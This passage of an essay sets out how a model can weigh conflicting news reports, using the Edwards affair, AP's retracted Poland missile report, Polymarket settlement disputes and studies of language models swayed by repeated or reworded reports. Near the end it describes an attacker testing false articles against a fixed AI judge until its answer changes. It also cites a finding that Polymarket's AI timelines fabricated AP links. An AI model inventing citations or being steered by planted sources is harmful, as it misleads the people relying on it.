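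Agreement among six poor sources is also, by itself, a sign of copying. Suppose the model initially thought there was a 90% chance that the six tabloids worked independently and a 10% chance that they all reprinted one story. Once all six contradict the wire, copying becomes by far the more likely explanation, and the wire is between five and six times as likely to be right as the tabloids. The model would need to have been about 99% sure that the tabloids were independent to side with them.

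Strict ranking is therefore safer when the model can't tell where the low-rated sources got their stories, or when someone could cheaply set up sites to plant a story. Weighting is safer when the reports show that the sources got the story independently, and its advantage grows as the gap in accuracy between high-rated and low-rated sources narrows. If a wire service is right 90% of the time on a subject and three independent tabloids are each right 80% of the time, strict ranking gets 90% of claims right and weighting gets about 94%.

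A reasonable compromise is for the model to weigh the evidence but side with low-rated outlets over a wire service only when they show that their reports have different origins, such as separate named witnesses, or produce a document anyone can inspect.

### When only the tabloid has the story

Strict ranking gives no guidance on an exclusive, because there is no high-rated report to follow. Suppose one tabloid reports the resignation and the wires have published nothing. The tabloid's report alone puts the odds that the story is true at 2.3 to 1, or 70%. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance a wire would have confirmed a true story of this kind by now, and no chance it would have confirmed a false one. The wires' silence then has a probability of 0.4 if the story is true and 1 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 0.4, lowering them to 0.93 to 1, or about even.

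The result depends heavily on the 0.6, which varies with the story and the time elapsed. News agencies routinely cover a finance minister's resignation, so the chance that one has confirmed a real resignation might rise from close to zero five minutes after the tabloid publishes to 0.95 by the next morning. If none has confirmed it by then, the probability that the minister resigned falls to about 10%.

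For some stories the chance of confirmation stays low for months:

- Few people know about a private scandal, those who do have reasons to lie, and editors may consider it none of their business.
- A newspaper may believe a damaging story but hold it back because it couldn't prove it in a libel case.
- In a remote place, the nearest agency correspondent may be days away and have no local contacts.

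If a wire service would confirm a true story only 10% of the time, its silence multiplies the odds that the tabloid's story is true by 0.9, which lowers the probability from 70% to 68%. The silence of ten outlets isn't ten independent pieces of evidence, since they often stay silent for the same reason.

The model should not believe a story more because newspapers are silent about it. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the example of Earl Warren, later governor of California, who told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of all. If sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence is at least slight evidence against one. A user who argues that the newspapers' silence proves a cover-up is making Warren's mistake. A possible cover-up can explain why the silence is only weak evidence against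 the story, but it doesn't make the silence evidence for it.

The model should attribute an exclusive to the tabloid, add that nobody else has confirmed it, and say whether one would expect confirmation by now. If the story is about someone with no public role and the user didn't ask about it, the model has little reason to repeat it.

### The *National Enquirer* and John Edwards

In October 2007 the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, reported that John Edwards, a former US senator running for the Democratic presidential nomination, was having an affair with Rielle Hunter, who had made films for his campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pulitzer for the National Enquirer* (2010) sets out what followed. In December the tabloid published a photograph of Hunter while she was pregnant, and her daughter was born in February 2008. That summer it ran photographs of Edwards meeting Hunter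 at a Beverly Hills hotel. Edwards denied the affair, then admitted it on August 8 but denied that he was the father. In January 2010 he admitted that he was.

For most of that time, the large newspapers and wire services published very little. Kim, writing in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), quotes an instruction to *Los Angeles Times* bloggers not to cover the story because the *Enquirer* was the only source. In practice, this was a strict ranking of sources. The *Charlotte Observer* instead used the tabloid's report as a tip for its own reporting. That is a better example for a model, which should search again when it finds a tabloid exclusive rather than base its answer on it.

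The weight of the silence as evidence depends on how hard other journalists had looked. The *New York Times*' public editor concluded that the paper had made only "a few perfunctory efforts" to verify the story (quoted in Barrett, 2008, *Edwards, Enquirer, Self-Examination…*). *An era ends in silence*, in the Los Angeles Times, makes the same criticism of the *New York Times* and many other papers. If these criticisms were right, the silence was almost worthless as evidence.

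CJR's *Conflationary Pressure* (2008) gives a different account, in which many reporters made calls and travelled to three states but couldn't confirm the sourcing. If so, their silence was only weak evidence against the story, because even a serious effort was unlikely to confirm a true story when the people involved were denying everything and another man had said he was the child's father. Edwards's denials were also weak evidence, since a married candidate would probably deny an affair whether or not there had been one.

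The *Enquirer*'s early evidence was thin too. Much of it had no stated source, and the Los Angeles Times' *On the Media* reports that the *Enquirer*'s editor acknowledged the paper had paid for some of the initial information. Payment gives people a reason to invent things, but it also helps explain why a newspaper that refuses to pay might miss a true story.

The evidence improved considerably in July 2008, when the tabloid's reporters confronted Edwards at the hotel. They had seen him there themselves, and other journalists now had a time and place to check. NPR's *'Enquirer' Drives Coverage Of Edwards Affair* (2008) describes the story as very difficult to confirm until then. ABC News stepped up its investigation after the hotel story and eventually told Edwards what it had found, which led to his admission. The network said it had confirmed "95% to 96%" of the tabloid's reporting.

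A model answering in late July 2008 should have treated Edwards's affair and the child's paternity as separate claims. The hotel meeting made the affair fairly likely but was much weaker evidence that he was the father. Edwards admitted the affair in August, but whether he was the father remained unsettled for another 17 months.

People remember the case because the tabloid was right, so it doesn't show how often tabloid exclusives are true. NPR mentions other successes, including the photograph that helped end Gary Hart's presidential campaign. CJR points to documents published in August 2008 suggesting that the *Enquirer* had got a 2006 story about a supposed child of Senator Edward Kennedy badly wrong.

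### The same facts in different words

To tell whether two accounts conflict, it is useful to ask, as Cattan and colleagues do, whether one person could reasonably agree with both. In one of their examples, one page gives the date of the *Titanic*'s departure as Wednesday 10 April 1912 and another gives only April 1912, so they do not conflict.

When a tabloid writes "Finance boss quits in fury" and a wire service writes "Finance minister steps down", the model can ignore the tone and compare who did what, when, and according to whom. If those match, it should state the facts plainly without mentioning a dispute. The fury is a separate claim, and the model should leave it out unless a source quotes somebody describing it.

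Some small differences in wording matter. "Axed" implies that the prime minister dismissed the minister. "Russian missile" and "Russian-made missile" can describe different events, because Ukraine's forces also use Russian-made weapons. That distinction caused much confusion in November 2022.

### AP's report of a strike on Poland

On November 15, 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs what happened at the Associated Press. At 1:32 p.m. Eastern, a reporter wrote in an internal chat that a senior US intelligence official had said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. An editor asked whether they needed a second source. The reporter replied that the decision was above his pay grade. Another editor, believing a senior colleague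 had approved the source, decided to publish, and AP sent the alert at 1:41 p.m.

An attack on Poland, a NATO member, could have drawn the whole alliance into the war. AP's alert reached thousands of news outlets, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. Reuters repeated the alert with attribution to AP. *Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing Two* (Grant and Pitas, 2022), the Reuters story, noted that the agency couldn't immediately confirm the information. The *Daily Mail* ran a headline about "Russian bombs". A Fox News report cited a "senior U.S. official", who may or may not have been AP's source.

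That evening, a model could have found two leading wire services, AP and Reuters, reporting the same claim as American broadcasters and a tabloid. But the AP and Reuters reports both relied on the same unnamed official.

Less prominent sources had better evidence. City A.M.'s *Russian missiles kill two people in Poland* quoted a reporter for the Polish station Radio ZET, who thought the object was most likely the remains of a missile that Ukraine had shot down. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that the military analyst Jarosław Wolski had published photographs from the site, said the missile could be a Russian cruise missile or a Ukrainian air defence missile, and urged people to wait for an official report. Ukranews' *US DoD Cannot Confirm That Russian Missiles Hit Poland* quoted a named Pentagon spokesman, who said he had no information to corroborate the reports. If the model had ranked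 sources strictly, it would have put AP above the radio reporter and the analyst and given the wrong answer. Weighing the evidence would have led it to say that nobody yet knew who had fired the missile.

A second source might not have prevented AP's error. A later version of AP's story, *U.S. responds after Russian missiles hit NATO member Poland* (2022), added that a second person had confirmed that "apparent Russian missiles" had struck the site. Semafor suggests that the original tip may have accurately described what senior officials believed in the first few minutes. If so, two officials could easily have repeated the same mistaken assessment.

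Shortly after midnight, AP warned newsrooms that three US officials had contradicted the report. That afternoon it took the story down and replaced it with *Correction* (AP, 2022), which explained that the missiles were Russian-made and that Ukraine had most likely fired them in defence against a Russian attack. AP also fired the reporter and reviewed its sourcing rules (Bauder, 2022, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*).

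### Whether the correction reached the copies

Some outlets acted on the correction. Boston.com, for example, replaced its copy of the story with AP's *Correction*. Others left the original uncorrected for years. An Irish news site's copy of Leicester's *Russian missiles crossed into Poland, killing two* had no correction in June 2026, and the Washington Free Beacon's copy of the Reuters story had none in April 2026. *Russian missiles cross into Poland during strike on Ukraine*, published by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, was also uncorrected in November 2025. These examples don't show what share of outlets corrected the story, because a search for the original wording finds only the copies that nobody replaced.

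Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, found 149 corrections on AP's website in one month of 2018. For more than half of them, the uncorrected story was still online at other outlets. Poynter also describes a case from July 2017, when AP wrongly reported that a Ukrainian journalist had been beaten to death. AP announced six days later that he had survived, but the original story remained on the sites of ABC News, Fox News and several newspapers. Poynter blames the way newspapers paste wire stories into their own publishing systems, so the copies aren't linked to the agency's version.

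Errors of this kind are rare among the roughly 2,000 stories AP was publishing a day. But when one occurs, a model that counts pages may find dozens of copies of the false report and only one correction. The model should follow the correction, because the copies relied on evidence AP has withdrawn. It should consider an outlet with its own source separately. AP's correction doesn't retract what an official told Fox, though the finding that Ukraine probably fired the missile counts against both AP's original report and Fox's.

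*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tells models to look for information that is both recent and credible. Recency alone isn't enough, because some of the most confident versions of the Poland story appeared hours after the first alert, and a newspaper can republish an old report at any time. The model should look for the latest version from the outlet that originated the report, or for later evidence from someone better placed to know. It needs to pay attention to dates to do this, but Khatri and colleagues found that publication dates played no measurable role in how a group of specialised classification models identified the type of conflict.

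A model should also treat a corrected report differently from an outdated one. A 2015 count of known planets was right at the time, so a model can give it as the figure for that year. AP's first report was wrong when AP published it, so the model should describe it as an error.

### What changes the weight of a report

The weight of a tabloid's report should depend on the subject, because a tabloid is more accurate about some subjects than others. A tabloid that is right 70% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time about celebrities' marriages and 60% of the time about ministries. Its report of a divorce would have a likelihood ratio of 9, and its report of a resignation a ratio of 1.5, so one report of a divorce would carry more weight than five independent reports of a resignation.

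Named evidence can matter more than the outlet's reputation. If a tabloid prints the minister's signed resignation letter, the model mostly needs to check whether the letter is genuine. The *Enquirer* later claimed to have "uncovered" a flight by Hunter on a private jet, a claim CJR criticises, but didn't say how it knew. AP's alert had a similar weakness, because readers couldn't judge how the official knew who had fired the missiles.

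An outlet's correction habits affect how much a model can learn by waiting. Suppose a wire service corrects 80% of its false stories within a week and never withdraws a true one. If a story has stood for a week without correction, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of five (1/0.2). If a tabloid corrects only 10% of its false stories in that time, a week without correction raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1 (1/0.9). The model has to check for corrections on the outlet's own page, because many copies of the story elsewhere will never be updated.

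A public correction can make a careful outlet look less reliable than one that never admits a mistake. AP's withdrawal of its report should lower a model's confidence in single-source alerts during wars, but it is also a reason to trust AP's older stories more.

### Example answers

For the contradiction over the minister's resignation, a model could write:

> The finance minister has probably resigned, but it isn't confirmed. A news agency reports that the minister resigned this morning, citing a senior ministry official. The newspaper reports I found all rely on the agency. Two tabloids deny it, each quoting an unnamed friend. I haven't found a resignation letter or a public statement.

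For the Edwards exclusive, as things stood in late July 2008:

> The *National Enquirer* reports that its journalists confronted John Edwards at a Beverly Hills hotel after he visited Rielle Hunter, and that he is the father of her child. Edwards has dismissed the report. Other news organisations haven't confirmed it, but that is only weak evidence against it, because affairs are hard to confirm. The account of the hotel meeting is specific enough to take seriously. I haven't seen good evidence about who the father is.

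For the two headlines about the minister:

> Yes, the finance minister has resigned. The tabloid and the news agency agree on that. The tabloid adds that the minister was furious but doesn't give a source.

For a user who asked on the evening of November 15, 2022 whether Russia had struck Poland:

> Nobody has established that yet. An explosion killed two people in a Polish village near Ukraine. AP quotes an unnamed US official who blames Russian missiles, and Reuters is repeating AP's report. The Pentagon says it can't corroborate this, and a Polish radio reporter thinks the object was probably the remains of a missile that Ukraine had shot down.

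For a user who asks the same question today:

> AP reported on November 15, 2022 that Russian missiles had hit Poland, but withdrew the report the next day. The missile was Russian-made, but Ukraine most likely fired it while defending itself against a Russian attack. Some news sites still carry the original report without the correction.

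## Prediction markets that settle bets by credible reporting

Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people bet on events such as elections and ceasefires. Many of its contracts pay out according to "a consensus of credible reporting". When the news is unclear, users have to decide what that phrase means, and they argue about it harder than most readers would because they have money at stake. Their arguments have produced working rules and some failures that a model given the same instruction can learn from.

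A winning bet pays $1 a share and a losing one pays nothing. To settle a contract on Polymarket, according to the company, somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. An objector must post an equal bond, which starts a second round. If somebody objects again, holders of a digital token called UMA debate the question in online chatrooms and then vote. Disputed contracts take four to six days to settle. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that UMA approved a change in August 2025 that restricts proposals to a list of experienced users.

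### The standing of the rules

The most detailed account of credible reporting comes from PolymarketGuide, a website that calls itself "an independent knowledge base" and doesn't name its maintainer on its welcome page. Its rules aren't binding, and its *All Precedents* presents them as summaries of past votes that supplement a contract's terms without overriding them.

PolymarketGuide also concedes that voters are inconsistent. In 2025 they insisted on the official result to settle a contract on the Detroit Grand Prix, although its terms allowed them to use press reports. A contract on New York's Democratic mayoral primary had similar terms and settled on press reports without objection.

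### Are the rules sound?

Under PolymarketGuide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting*, tabloids and sensational sites can't establish a consensus even if they all agree. Its examples include the *Daily Mail*, the *New York Post* and the *Daily Beast*, the last two partly because of their headlines and language. Style is a poor test of accuracy, but the rule does less harm in a market than it would in a model's answers, because settlement can often wait until a better source reports the story. The rule fails when the contract expires before that happens. For example, a contract on whether John Edwards was having an affair would presumably have settled as "No" at the end of 2007, when the *National Enquirer* was almost alone in reporting it.

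Another rule is that any number of weak sources cannot outweigh one credible report. This strict ranking loses a little accuracy when the weak sources really are independent. Markets have an extra reason to accept that loss, because a trader can profit by planting a story. But relying on one source gives a manipulator a single target. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map. Someone allegedly edited the map to change the result.

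PolymarketGuide is right that several articles repeating one CNN report don't corroborate it. But it makes an exception for articles that cite Reuters or AP, because news agencies are often the original source of verified information. A single agency report may be enough if it is clear, direct and free of speculation, and no other credible source conflicts with it.

The exception rests on a confusion between accuracy and independence. One report from a very accurate agency can justify a confident answer, but copies of that report add as little as copies of a CNN report.

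AP's false alert about Russian missiles in Poland shows how a market could pay out on a mistaken report. The alert was clear and direct, and the Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied it. If a contract had been open on whether Russian missiles would hit Poland, a user could have proposed "Yes" at 1:45 p.m. Without an objection, the contract would have paid out at 3:45 p.m., more than eight hours before AP warned newsrooms about the story. The precedents that PolymarketGuide lists allow a proposal to stand if it had enough evidence when submitted, even if contrary evidence emerges later.

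A better exception would depend on how the agency got its information. One report is enough if an AP reporter watched two presidents sign a treaty, but if the reporter is quoting one unnamed official, the market should not settle yet.

Agreement across the political spectrum also counts in a claim's favour, for example when *The New York Times*, Reuters and Fox News all report it in similar terms. This makes sense when the main risk is partisan bias. Suppose, using invented figures, that each outlet runs 90% of true stories and 30% of false ones that help its side, but 60% of true stories and 5% of false ones that hurt it. A report then multiplies the odds that a story is true by 3 if the story helps the outlet's side and by 12 if it hurts it. If two outlets on opposite sides report the story independently, the odds rise by a factor of 36, compared with 9 if both are on the side it helps.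 The rule is hard to apply abroad because the chart of political leanings that PolymarketGuide recommends covers only American outlets.

Contracts on wars, ceasefires and diplomacy sometimes require a "wide" or "overwhelming" consensus. PolymarketGuide's *Wide Consensus* says that even official statements may need corroboration, and that a trade deal may require statements from both governments. A stricter standard is reasonable where early reports are often wrong and officials have reasons to mislead. For a trade deal, statements from both governments are a better test than the number of outlets reporting it, since AP's false alert reached thousands of outlets. Each government would know whether it had agreed to the deal, and either might gain by denying a false claim.

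### Zelensky's suit

In 2025 Polymarket offered a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would appear in a suit between May 22 and June 30. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, he attended a NATO event on June 24 in a matching jacket and trousers that were less traditional in shape than classic Western tailoring. Dozens of outlets called it a suit, and Bankless lists the BBC, PBS and *The New York Times* among them.

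The first answer was "Yes", but users objected, and the question went to UMA's voters three times. PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that "Yes" never got more than 8% of the voting power. The contract settled as "No" on July 8, after $242 million of trading. More than 57% of that trading took place in the last six days, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

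PolymarketGuide defends the result by arguing that sensational outlets put "suit" in their headlines while their articles described only a suit jacket. It also notes that *The New York Times* used both terms. The defence is weak because the BBC and PBS are not tabloids, and under PolymarketGuide's own rules their reports should have carried considerable weight.

The list of precedents offers a better explanation. In May, UMA's voters decided that a similar outfit was not a suit, and they kept to a technical definition in the later votes. PolymarketGuide acknowledges that such a definition can prevail even if a stronger consensus of credible reporting emerges afterwards.

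The photographs were public, so the dispute was over whether the outfit counted as a suit. A journalist who writes "suit" is describing the clothes quickly, not deciding whether they satisfy a contract. A model answering the same question could describe the outfit, say that many major outlets called it a suit, and add that Polymarket's contract settled the other way.

### Venezuela's two winners

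The dispute over Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024 was partly about who had won. The electoral council, which was aligned with President Nicolás Maduro, declared that he had won with around 51% of the vote, to 44% for his opponent, Edmundo González. GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reported that the opposition and a number of world leaders didn't believe the result, and that independent exit polls indicated a González win.

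The contract's primary source was official information from Venezuela, but a consensus of credible reporting would "also suffice". After the council's announcement, Maduro's chances on the market stood at 95%, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. CriptoNoticias reports that Polymarket first showed Maduro as the winner, then put the result under review and finally paid those who had backed González. According to Hall, more than $6 million had changed hands.

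The essay *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* argues that Polymarket should have foreseen this, because the UN had already judged Venezuela's 2018 elections to be neither free nor credible. The terms didn't explain what to do if the official result and press reports disagreed. They called the official result "primary", which implies that it comes first, but said press reports would "also suffice", which implies that those reports can settle the matter alone.

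The press could also report the council's announcement accurately while doubting that Maduro had received the most votes. A market has to pay somebody, but a model can report both the announcement and the doubts, explain who controls the council and say what the exit polls showed.

### Facts, words and interests

Better reporting could have helped to establish who got more votes in Venezuela. It would not have settled these disputes:

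- In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement, and traders with $345 million at stake argued over whether it met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, notes that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.
- After US forces captured Maduro, traders disagreed over whether the operation was an invasion. Polymarket required an offensive intended to establish control over territory, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*.
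- A contract on the end of a US government shutdown depended on a government website. Hall explains that President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12 but the website changed only on November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

A model that faces such a dispute gains little by searching for more articles. It should find out which definition or source the question depends on and, if the user hasn't chosen one, give the answer under each.

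Conflicts of interest are a separate problem, because a voter who understands both the facts and the wording can still vote for the answer that makes them money. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of contracts reach a vote, according to Webull. A lawsuit covered in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleges that the process is open to manipulation.

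A lopsided vote is poor evidence of a consensus when a few people hold most of the votes and some of them stand to gain from the result. But this doesn't prove that the voters got a particular case wrong. The May decision supported those who voted "No" on the suit, whatever bets they held.

### Language models as judges

A model has no bets to protect, so several groups have tried using one to settle contracts. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three models on 1,189 questions from KalshiBench, a public collection. The questions came from 703 markets on Kalshi, a rival exchange that settles disputes itself. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten documents, which all three models received. Each model then answered yes or no and stated its confidence.

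Kota compared single models with two kinds of group. In one, the models voted without seeing one another's answers. In the other, they read one another's answers and reasoning and could revise their own before a final vote.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
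| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

The OpenAI model is GPT-5 Nano in Kota's text but GPT-4o in the tables. Always answering "No" would have scored 59%. The weighted vote beat the best single model by only 12 questions, which could be due to chance.

If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong too in 77% of cases. Some of this must come from the shared documents. For example, all three models wrongly answered "No" when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season, because none of the ten documents mentioned him hosting.

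Other mistakes came from how the models reasoned about missing evidence. When asked whether a share index had passed a certain level, they received only old forecasts and answered "No", although the index had passed it. Kota's design forced them to choose yes or no, and Kota suggests letting future models report that the evidence is insufficient.

The counts don't support Kota's explanation that the debate did poorly because confident models talked others out of correct answers. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two. Yet the debating group got about 80 fewer questions right than the majority vote. Its models were already doing worse before they saw one another's reasoning. When all three agreed at that stage, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the voting test. Something else probably differed between the two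 runs, so the experiment doesn't show that debate is harmful.

Agreement between the independent models was more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for improving accuracy. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When they agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. A market could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to people. But 12 of the 563 confident, unanimous answers were wrong, and no one could have identified them from the votes.

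The study measures how well models match Kalshi's decisions, not how well they judge sources. Kota gave the models no source ratings and treated all the documents alike. Current models would probably score higher than these three, but they could still share mistakes if they all read the same pages.

Kota also describes an earlier test by Chainlink Labs, which builds data services for blockchains. A single model, GPT-4o, matched 89.3% of 1,660 settled Polymarket outcomes. It got 99.7% of sports questions right but only 84.3% of political ones. Chainlink didn't exclude events that the model might have learned about in training, and it used only heavily traded contracts, which tend to have plenty of coverage.

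UMA has deployed its own system, the Optimistic Truth Bot. One part sends each question either to a program that looks up data or to a model that searches the web, and another part checks the answer against current Polymarket prices. The bot can also answer "Too Early". It costs about half a cent per question. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another. The price check can catch careless errors, but prices aren't an independent source, because traders read the same news and bet partly on how they expect the contract to settle.

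Polymarket also uses AI to write news timelines that appear beside some bets, although these play no role in settling contracts. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) found 353 links to AP stories that didn't exist. One entry credited the *Financial Times* with reporting a US-Iran deal, but its link led to a site in a pro-Russian network that had distorted the newspaper's article. A judge that trusted the name on the citation would have treated propaganda as a top-tier report, so it needs to open the link and check the publisher.

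### The case for a fixed AI judge

Hall proposes choosing the AI model that will settle a contract before anyone bets on it. The contract's creator would specify the model's exact version, the prompt and the information sources it may use, and would record the model and prompt on a blockchain so that nobody could change them later. When the contract ended, the model would run and its answer would decide who gets paid. Hall's article appeared on the site of a16z crypto, which belongs to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hall works with its research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain projects, so he has an interest in the subject, though his arguments can still be judged on their merits.

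The plan deals well with conflicts of interest. The model owns no tokens, and it doesn't face UMA's penalty for voters it counts as wrong, a penalty that gives people a reason to vote as they expect the majority to. The plan could also reduce disputes about what words mean. Before betting on Zelensky's clothes, traders could have shown the chosen model a photograph of the May outfit and asked whether it was a suit.

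Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that a judge has to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can allow for its known tendencies. That would be fair to traders, but would make the market less useful as a source of information. If traders expect the model to misjudge the Venezuelan election, the price will reflect the model's likely error as well as the likely election result. Hall makes the same complaint about today's markets, where prices partly reflect guesses about how the voters who settle the bets will rule.

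He also concedes that someone could plant stories in the sources the model reads, and recommends using several different ones. Several sources help only if they have different origins. Fixing the model in advance may make this attack easier, because if the model is publicly available, an attacker can test one false article after another on it until the answer changes. A group of human voters is harder to test in this way.

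A fixed model would still need well-written terms. For the Venezuelan election, the prompt would have had to specify whether the electoral council or the press took priority. If it had repeated Polymarket's wording, the model would have faced the same contradiction as the voters who settled the market, and its answer would have been just as hard to defend to whoever lost the bet.

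## How people and models respond to repeated reports

A pure copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a reader's confidence. Psychologists have tested whether people follow this rule, and computer scientists have run similar tests on language models. Both people and models tend to break it, though not always.

### When people discount a shared source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) gave 240 people news articles on a disputed question. For one group, four articles took the same side and each cited a different expert. For another, the four articles all cited the same expert. A third group read articles that showed no consensus. The first two groups' confidence differed by only 2 points on a 100-point scale, and both were much more confident than the third.

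The experiment had perhaps 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the true gap could be as large as 8 points. *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), by the same researchers, is stronger evidence. Across four experiments, people were about equally confident whether the articles drew on several primary sources or on one, even when they had just said that several sources were more believable.

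One charitable explanation is that readers doubt the experts are independent, since four economists may all be working from the same government statistics. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*. People again treated one source much like several when it was unclear whether the experts had separate data, but they put more confidence in the separate sources when the researchers made the separation obvious. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, also found that people respond to several kinds of dependence among those advising them.

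People can discount a shared source if they can see that it is shared. Newspapers rarely credit the agency copy they use, so readers usually can't easily tell.

Repetition can also persuade people who aren't counting sources. People rate a statement as more accurate if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This effect can outweigh the credibility of the source, according to research cited in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). A reader who believes a claim after seeing it in four copied articles may have mistaken them for independent sources, or the claim may have become familiar. Researchers can separate these two explanations more easily in a model, because they can vary the number of sources and the amount of repetition independently.

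### Authority against repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models, which anyone can download, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, organisations and events. Each pair consists of two tables that differ in one value, such as a person's date of birth. Each model is given both tables and must choose between the two values. Because the subjects are invented, it can't answer from what it learned in training. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer.

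The researchers measure source preference by the change in an answer's probability when they add source names to the tables. Suppose a model gives one date of birth a probability of 50% when neither table names a source. If the probability rises to 65% when a government registry supplies that date and a social media user supplies the other, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers present every pair in both orders, since models also favour answers because of their position.

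Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second and individuals last. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

The sources and the facts were both invented. The newspapers had names like "The Herald" with a fictional town added, so the models were responding to the kind of source and not to its record. A fake local paper could presumably gain the same preference by choosing a suitable name. Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable way to check its preferences, since in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its answers had shown.

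The researchers then set a government agency against social media, the top and bottom of the ranking, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift towards it | Which claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |
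| One table with two accounts named at the top | 6.2 points | Government |

Repeating the table swayed the models much more than adding a second account did. When one account posted the same table twice, the models' preference for government sources reversed, even though the repeat added no new evidence. Two accounts sharing one table hardly moved the models, although two people who had checked separately would be better evidence than one. The models usually preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared once.

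The size of these shifts may be different in ordinary use, because the test made the models pick one of two equally plausible answers without step-by-step reasoning. When the models were also offered "Can't be answered", arguably the best answer, most still usually picked a side, and 11 of 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before. This check did not cover the effect of repetition.

### Copies, rewordings and outlet names

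Metales and colleagues used a task closer to reading the news. They wrote claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and put them in reports from invented outlets. Four models judged whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models that can run on a local computer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are larger models from Google. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted:

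| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Without a report, the models accepted almost none of these claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which is unsurprising because nothing in the reports distinguished the two. Accepting a false claim on the basis of one report isn't necessarily a mistake in reasoning, since most people would believe a newspaper about somebody's birthplace.

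Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly made the mistake of becoming more confident after seeing copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to become more confident. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, three copies turned 22 rejections into acceptances and 12 acceptances into rejections, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect persisted when the models could answer "unsure" instead of only true or false. With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three reports in different words.

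Gemini 2.5 Pro was more cautious about identical texts than about differently worded ones. This makes some sense, because separate reporters rarely write the same sentences, but it is the most worrying result in practice, because anyone can have a language model reword a story in seconds. Llama 3.2 trusted identical copies more than reworded ones.

The names on the reports mattered as well. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, compared with 71% when they came from three. For phi4 the figures were 62% and 90%. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, a second name made little difference, but those models had to choose between rival claims rather than judge one claim at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50% of the claims when the three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, compared with 76% when they carried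 the names of invented outlets. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival outlets may look suspicious.

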